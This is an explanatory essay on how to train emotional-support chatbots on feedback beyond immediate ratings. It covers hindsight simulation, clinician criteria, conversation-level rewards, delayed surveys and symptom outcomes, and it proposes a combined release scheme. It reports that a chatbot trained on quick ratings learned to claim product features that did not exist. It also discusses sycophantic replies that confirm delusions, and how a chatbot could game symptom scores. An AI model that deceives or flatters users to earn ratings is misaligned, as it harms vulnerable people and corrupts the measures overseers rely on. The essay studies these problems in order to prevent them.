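Of the five measures, only the attorneys general's letter focuses mainly on sycophancy. Dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Chai, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might already violate state law, and asked for safety tests before release and independent audits. The letter cannot compel companies to comply. If companies agreed, the tests could still affect training, because a developer that cannot release a sycophantic model has a reason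 to reduce the weight on any reward that produces one.

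## Feedback designs for emotional support that look beyond the immediate rating

Regulators have begun to ask for sycophancy tests but have not told developers what to train on instead of quick ratings. Researchers and companies have worked on five main alternatives, which differ in who judges the chatbot and how long the judge waits before doing so.

| Design | Who judges, and when | Tried on real people in distress? |
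|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | A rater who has seen simulated consequences | No, only on volunteers in a shopping exercise |
| Expert grading | Clinicians who read replies against written criteria | Yes, in ChatGPT since October 2025, though OpenAI measured the replies and not users' health |
| Conversation-level reward | A language model that plays the user until the chat ends | No |
| Delayed reports | The user, in a later session or some days afterwards | Apparently not for chatbots, though social media companies use similar surveys |
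| Outcome measures | The patient, through regular symptom questionnaires | Yes, in psychotherapy, where the scores guide a human therapist |

### Judging advice once its consequences are known

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. It can therefore earn a better rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to delay the rating until the rater has seen what followed. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

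1. A user asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the user has to ask about them.
2. The user buys one product or none.
3. A second model, called the world model, simulates the result. For example, the new television turns out to lack the 8K resolution that the user needed.
4. A rater compares two such episodes, including their outcomes, and picks the better one.
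5. The chatbot trains on these choices with the usual methods.

In the main experiments, a large Llama model served as both the simulated human and the world model. The researchers scored the true benefit to the user as −1 if the product they bought failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

A small Llama chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Simulated customers rated it 0.97 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average true benefit was −0.71. Training with hindsight, where customers gave ratings after seeing simulated outcomes, raised the benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate. Its errors do not depend on what the chatbot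 told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

Two hundred people each used one of two trained chatbots to shop. They rated the chatbot after the conversation and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
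| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback comes closer to a person's true interests as the rater sees further ahead. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the consequences still unseen after N steps can change a comparison by at most

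γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest) / (1 − γ).

For example, if each step is a week, γ = 0.9 and the weekly benefit is between 0 and 1, then up to 9 points of discounted benefit are still unseen at the time of the conversation, up to 3.1 after ten weeks and up to 0.04 after a year. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout, so it does not cover Bob, whose preferences the system changes.

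Emotional advice would be much harder to simulate than shopping advice. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, but a world model would have to predict the silent sister's response from her brother's account of her. If that account is unfair, the simulated outcome probably will be too. Users may also never gain hindsight. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, and a man who never calls his sister doesn't find out what she would have said.

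The evidence that the method reduces sycophancy in general is slight. A separate test measured how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, with lower scores being better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. These differences are small. People tested the finished chatbots, but the training feedback came from a simulated rater.

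### Clinicians and written criteria

The clinicians who helped with OpenAI's October 2025 update wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety or gave general advice. The company defined the possible harms, measured them, had outside experts review the definitions, trained the model and adjusted the product, then measured again. It used written guides describing good and bad replies to teach the model and track its performance.

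| Conversations about | Fewer undesirable replies in live use, by OpenAI's estimate | Fewer undesirable replies, by clinicians' judgment | Replies that met the guide in an automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar concerns | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated scores improved most, as one would expect when the same guides shape both the training and the tests. The clinicians' figures are more independent, but some of the gap may come from the choice of older model, since the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI's estimates and automated tests used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians also judged deliberately difficult conversations.

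The clinicians' agreement of 71–77% is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how often they called a reply undesirable. If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each called only a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% would be only slightly better than that.

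More graders would help if the disagreements were mistakes. If every reply has a correct verdict and each clinician independently finds it with the same probability, 74% agreement implies that one clinician is right about 85% of the time and a majority of three about 94% of the time. But two good therapists may disagree about whether to challenge a grieving man tonight or next week because they have different views of therapy, and a majority vote would make the more common view the rule without resolving the disagreement.

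Fixed criteria also don't adjust as a person's needs change during a long conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one person may need reassurance first, understanding later and practical guidance at the end. A checklist that rewards comfort in every reply would still favour comfort when the man with the silent sister is ready to decide what to say to her.

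Experts might find it easier to say what is wrong with a reply than what would be ideal. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that developers should mainly collect what people reject. Cheng reasons that preferences depend on context and can't be captured in a finite list, whereas errors are separate, checkable and stable. As the list of prohibitions grows, the replies still allowed should therefore become safer. The paper offers a theory and some predictions but no experiment.

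The argument works well for a reply that confirms a delusion or gives a method of suicide. It works less well for prolonged comfort, because whether that is an error depends on the person and the moment. Cheng accepts that this approach may not work for tone and helpfulness. A list of prohibitions could also lead a chatbot to give timid, bland replies, because they break very few rules.

Clinicians can read only thousands of the many millions of replies a popular chatbot writes, so a model has to apply their criteria to the rest. The model will miss some of the subtler failures, as the judge models did when Williams and colleagues tried to filter harmful conversations out of training.

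### Rewarding the whole conversation

Rewarding each reply separately can penalize a good question, because the question helps only after the user answers it. Several recent projects instead reward progress over a whole conversation. They use a language model to play the user, since no company could hold millions of practice conversations with people in distress.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, wrote or generated 2,222 scenarios of four kinds: comforting someone, keeping a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after the chatbot's own mistake, and building rapport. The simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the chatbot, and updates both after every reply. Each scenario has a starting point, a realistic good ending and a clear failure. On either score, movement towards the good ending counts as

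progress = (final − start) / (good ending − start),

with a maximum of 1, while movement towards failure counts down to −1. Suppose a user's negative emotion falls from 75 to 48 when a good ending would be 30, which is progress of 0.6. If the relationship score rises from 15 to 29 and a good ending would be 50, that is progress of 0.4. With equal weights, the conversation earns 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models, which were good at comforting people and building rapport but struggled to keep a boundary when the user pushed. When a scenario tests boundaries, a good ending leaves the user less frustrated and still talking, though not necessarily happy with the refusal. This goal is closer to what a sycophantic chatbot needs to learn than comfort alone. Training on the simulated user's scores raised one small model's result from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means no change in the user's state.

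The reward still depends on how the user feels about the chatbot. If the simulated user calms down when the chatbot gives in, the chatbot is rewarded for giving in. The scenario's author has to anticipate this and instruct the simulator accordingly, much as Williams and colleagues decided in advance which of their simulated users would reward harmful advice.

A single score at the end also gives little information about which replies helped. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents what the user still needs as three numbers, for understanding, emotional warmth and encouragement to act. A reply's reward is how much it reduces the distance to (0, 0, 0), where every need is met. A user at (2, 3, 6) is 7 units away, because √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. A reply that moves her to (2, 1, 2) reduces the distance to 3 and receives a reward of 4.

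Each reply also gets credit for later progress, discounted by 5% per turn. For example, a question that gains no points itself gets 1.9 if the next reply gains 2. This addresses a problem Nie and colleagues encountered at Meta, where a model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks undervalued clarifying questions.

The extra detail made a large difference in the simulation. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 15.7 on a test of emotional support before training, 28.2 after training on conversation totals, and 58.2 with Zhang and colleagues' method. Replacing the judge model changed the final scores by at most 2.7 points, although the three language models may well rate the same kinds of comfort highly.

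Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed feedback is hard to get outside a simulation. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a method for building simulated users, notes that training them on human-like conversation doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour over many turns. Human judges may still be assessing simulated conversations. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), three professional annotators ranked complete support conversations in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help.

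These rewards also don't measure what happens after the conversation ends. The man may feel calm and understood at midnight but send his sister an unforgivable message the next morning.

### Asking people later

A company could choose conversations at random and ask the users a week later whether the advice helped. With enough answers, it could train a model to predict them and use the predictions as a reward. This would be one way for OpenAI to keep its promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

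The best evidence comes from social media, where companies have long sought better measures than clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms were already asking users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Some also ask users about their previous session when they reopen the app. Surveying a random sample keeps the heaviest clickers from dominating the results.

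Few people answer, so the platforms predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which is weak but useful. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, choosing the best of four drafts with perfect knowledge of their quality improves the reply by about 1.03 standard deviations on average. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is about 0.21. Predicting how someone will feel about advice a week later could be harder still, because much of what happens that week is not in the conversation.

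What people say they want differs from what holds their attention. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) showed 806 users the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm ranked highest for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. Users wanted its selection slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18), even though in Twitter's own trials, the algorithm had kept people on the site longer.

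The researchers then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A survey can therefore reproduce the bias it was meant to correct. The man with the silent sister might sincerely say that he wants more replies that take his side.

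When users wanted several tweets equally, giving priority to those without hostility largely avoided this problem. This supports combining users' stated wishes with a separate standard. However, users answered the questions right after reading each tweet, so the study compared their considered answers with their behaviour but did not test the effect of asking later.

The wording of a delayed question would matter a lot. Workshop participants found that most answers on five-point scales were 4 or 5, and that asking whether people liked a post gave different results from asking whether it was good for the world. They had more success with narrow questions. Unwanted contact from strangers could be reduced, for example, while changes to a feed's ranking typically moved general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. For a chatbot, "Did you send the message, and do you regret it?" would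 probably be more informative than "How satisfied are you with your life?"

Next-session surveys reach only the people who return, so a company would also have to contact those who left. Delaying the survey also wouldn't help with someone like Bob, whom the system has already won over.

### Symptom scores in therapy and in chatbot trials

Some psychotherapists already track how their patients are doing through routine outcome monitoring, in which patients fill in a short questionnaire about symptoms and daily life, often before each session. Software compares each patient's scores with the usual course of similar patients and alerts the therapist if the patient is doing worse than expected. The therapist then decides how to respond, for example by asking what is wrong, changing the approach or bringing in a colleague.

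Giving therapists feedback on their patients' progress has a small measured benefit. In *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration* (2021), de Jong, Conijn and colleagues combined 58 studies and found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen patient whose therapist received feedback would have about a 54% chance of doing better than one whose therapist did not. An earlier Cochrane review by Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues (2016) found no clear effect overall, but some benefit for patients who were not progressing as expected.

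A therapy chatbot could use such scores without being trained on them. If someone's depression score had risen for three weeks, the app could change its approach or direct the person to a clinician. Using the scores as a reward signal would be a much bigger step, and therapists' experience with monitoring is not evidence that it would work.

Trials of therapy chatbots measure symptoms. The best known is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* by Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), which tested Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned on expert-written dialogues. The researchers assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list; after eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2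 points. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot.

This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can help people with symptoms. But the trial compared Therabot with waiting, which is easy to outperform, and staff supervised the conversations. Since the trial tested a finished product, it can't show whether Therabot worked because experts had written its training dialogues, because it encouraged people to practise useful techniques, or because being able to talk at any hour comforted them. Testing the feedback design would require two versions of Therabot that differed only in the feedback used to train them.

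Chatbots have done less well in comparisons with an active alternative. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues gave 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression either a generative AI tool called Limbic Care or digital workbooks for six weeks. The AI group used its material 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long, so engagement alone would have clearly favoured the AI tool, but symptoms improved about equally in the two groups. Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapy for 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukraine. Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and by 45–50% with therapists. Both trials again tested products.

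### How many people an outcome takes

Outcomes are closer to what matters than ratings are, but they are scarce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. For d = 0.1, that comes to about 1,570. On the depression questionnaire used in the Therabot trial, 0.1 standard deviations is only about 0.6 points out of 27, but a shift of that size across a very large number of users could matter. Halving the effect to 0.05, the upper end of what ranking changes typically do to wellbeing, quadruples the requirement to about 6,280.

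If 30% of participants drop out, a company has to recruit about 2,240 people per group to finish with 1,570. It would need about 4,060 per group at the dropout rate of the four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

Comparing users' symptoms after a month of conversation gives the company one comparison between two versions of a model. Each symptom score may reflect hundreds of replies, along with a new job, a course of medication or a reconciliation. A thumbs-up refers to a particular reply, and users can give one after any message. Even at Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, ten million replies a day would bring about 10,000 hearts. Training needs frequent signals about particular replies, so outcomes such as symptom scores are better suited to judging a nearly finished model.

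### A scheme that combines the signals

Developers could use each signal for the task it suits. The following scheme uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find failures, expert judgments to set the reward, and user outcomes to decide whether to release a model.

The company would first use thumbs-down clicks, complaints and corrections to choose conversations for review. Evidence from Facebook offers some support for this. People there used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook added simple negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to its ranking, users rated posts 3.3% higher on being worth their time, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. But because flattered users have no complaint to make, the reviewers would also need a random sample of conversations, and some highly rated ones on subjects such as relationships,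 where sycophancy is common. The model would not be directly rewarded for a thumbs-up.

Clinicians and other experts would then read the selected conversations and use what they found to write criteria for the reward. For factual beliefs, the criteria could include the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived. For personal advice, the criteria would have to reward both warmth and candour, or the chatbot might learn to lecture people. Graders who had not written the criteria would regularly judge a fresh sample of conversations. If the automated score kept rising while these graders saw no improvement, the model would probably be exploiting the criteria.

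A version that passed the company's behaviour tests would go to randomly chosen volunteers, who would answer questions about symptoms, loneliness and regretted decisions at the start and after one and two months. The company would commit in advance to a result that would stop the release. Ruling out a worsening of 0.1 standard deviations would take the same 1,570 people per group if the update truly makes no difference. The company should survey vulnerable users separately. About 390 of them per group would be enough to detect a worsening of 0.2 standard deviations.

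Suppose an update raises thumbs-up clicks by 3% and the clinicians find nothing wrong, but distress among vulnerable users rises by 0.2 standard deviations. Under this scheme, the company would hold the update back and look for the cause.

Companies update their models too often to run such a trial each time. Social media platforms partly solve this problem by keeping a random group of users on the old version for 6–12 months and measuring the combined effect of all the changes since. A chatbot company could do the same, and move everyone off the old version immediately if it proved unsafe. This method detects harm late and can't identify which change caused it, but it would catch a slow drift towards flattery that no single update made obvious.

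Parts of this scheme are in use, but the combination appears to be untested. It would also be no better than its criteria. If the experts dislike religion or think every estranged family should reconcile, the chatbot will learn the same attitude.

### Objections

An adult who prefers an affectionate chatbot that takes his side may fairly ask why a panel of clinicians should have a say in that choice. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would probably agree.

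A thumbs-up affects more than the person who gives it, because training combines it with everyone else's ratings and changes the chatbot even for people who never clicked. Without thumbs ratings in the reward, users could still ask for a warmer tone, disagree with the chatbot or choose another product. OpenAI already offers tone settings, and after the 2025 rollback it said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the default behaviour, which would at least make the collective choice deliberate.

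Experts' criteria do restrict people, however, so their scope should be narrow. Clinicians have good grounds to decide how a chatbot should respond to suicidal plans or signs of psychosis, but much weaker grounds to decide whether a woman should leave her husband. For questions like hers, the chatbot could ask what she hopes to achieve and the company could later ask whether she had achieved it, as therapists do when they set goals with a patient. This does not fully meet the objection, since a person's goal can be part of the problem, as someone with anorexia may want help to eat less. It seems right to let adults choose a flattering chatbot if they know what they are choosing, but someone in the middle of a delusion is badly placed to consent to having it confirmed.

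Any measure used as a reward can be gamed. A chatbot trained to lower depression scores might persuade people to describe their symptoms more mildly, or send its most cheering messages on the day of the questionnaire. The scheme reduces this incentive by keeping the scores out of training, but the company would still choose between versions by their scores, and repeated selection can favour the same tricks, though more slowly. Someone other than the chatbot should therefore ask the questions, and clinicians should interview some of the participants. Researchers should also try to follow everyone who started, or a version could look better simply because its unhappiest users had left.

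Symptom scores are private health information, and linking them to intimate conversations makes both more sensitive. A leak could expose someone's depression to an employer. The company might also use the scores for advertising, or to learn which lonely users are most likely to pay. A release decision requires only the results for each group, so an outside research body could recruit a few thousand consenting volunteers, hold their individual answers and send the company the averages. Training directly on outcomes would require linking scores to individual conversations, which is another reason to avoid it. Searching for vulnerable users is harder to defend, because the company has to infer something about people's health before it can invite them. Volunteers could report their own history instead, although those in the worst state may be the least likely to volunteer.

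**Commercial cost.** A company that waits two months for outcomes may lose users to one that doesn't. Experience from social media suggests that the loss can be temporary. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above its earlier level after three months. When Facebook removed some quality standards from the feeds of a random group of users, their activity rose slightly in the first month but was lower than other users' two years later. A chatbot safeguard may not drive users away even in the short term. OpenAI reports that, for a 2026 update meant to recognise risks that emerge gradually, testers had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the new safety summaries.

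Safeguards are less likely to disappoint people in those everyday chats than in other conversations, though, and a companion app that makes its money from attachment has more to lose than YouTube did. Measuring harm also creates records that the families now suing chatbot companies could demand in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise against measuring it. A legal duty on all large providers to measure outcomes would remove the advantage a company gains by not measuring them.
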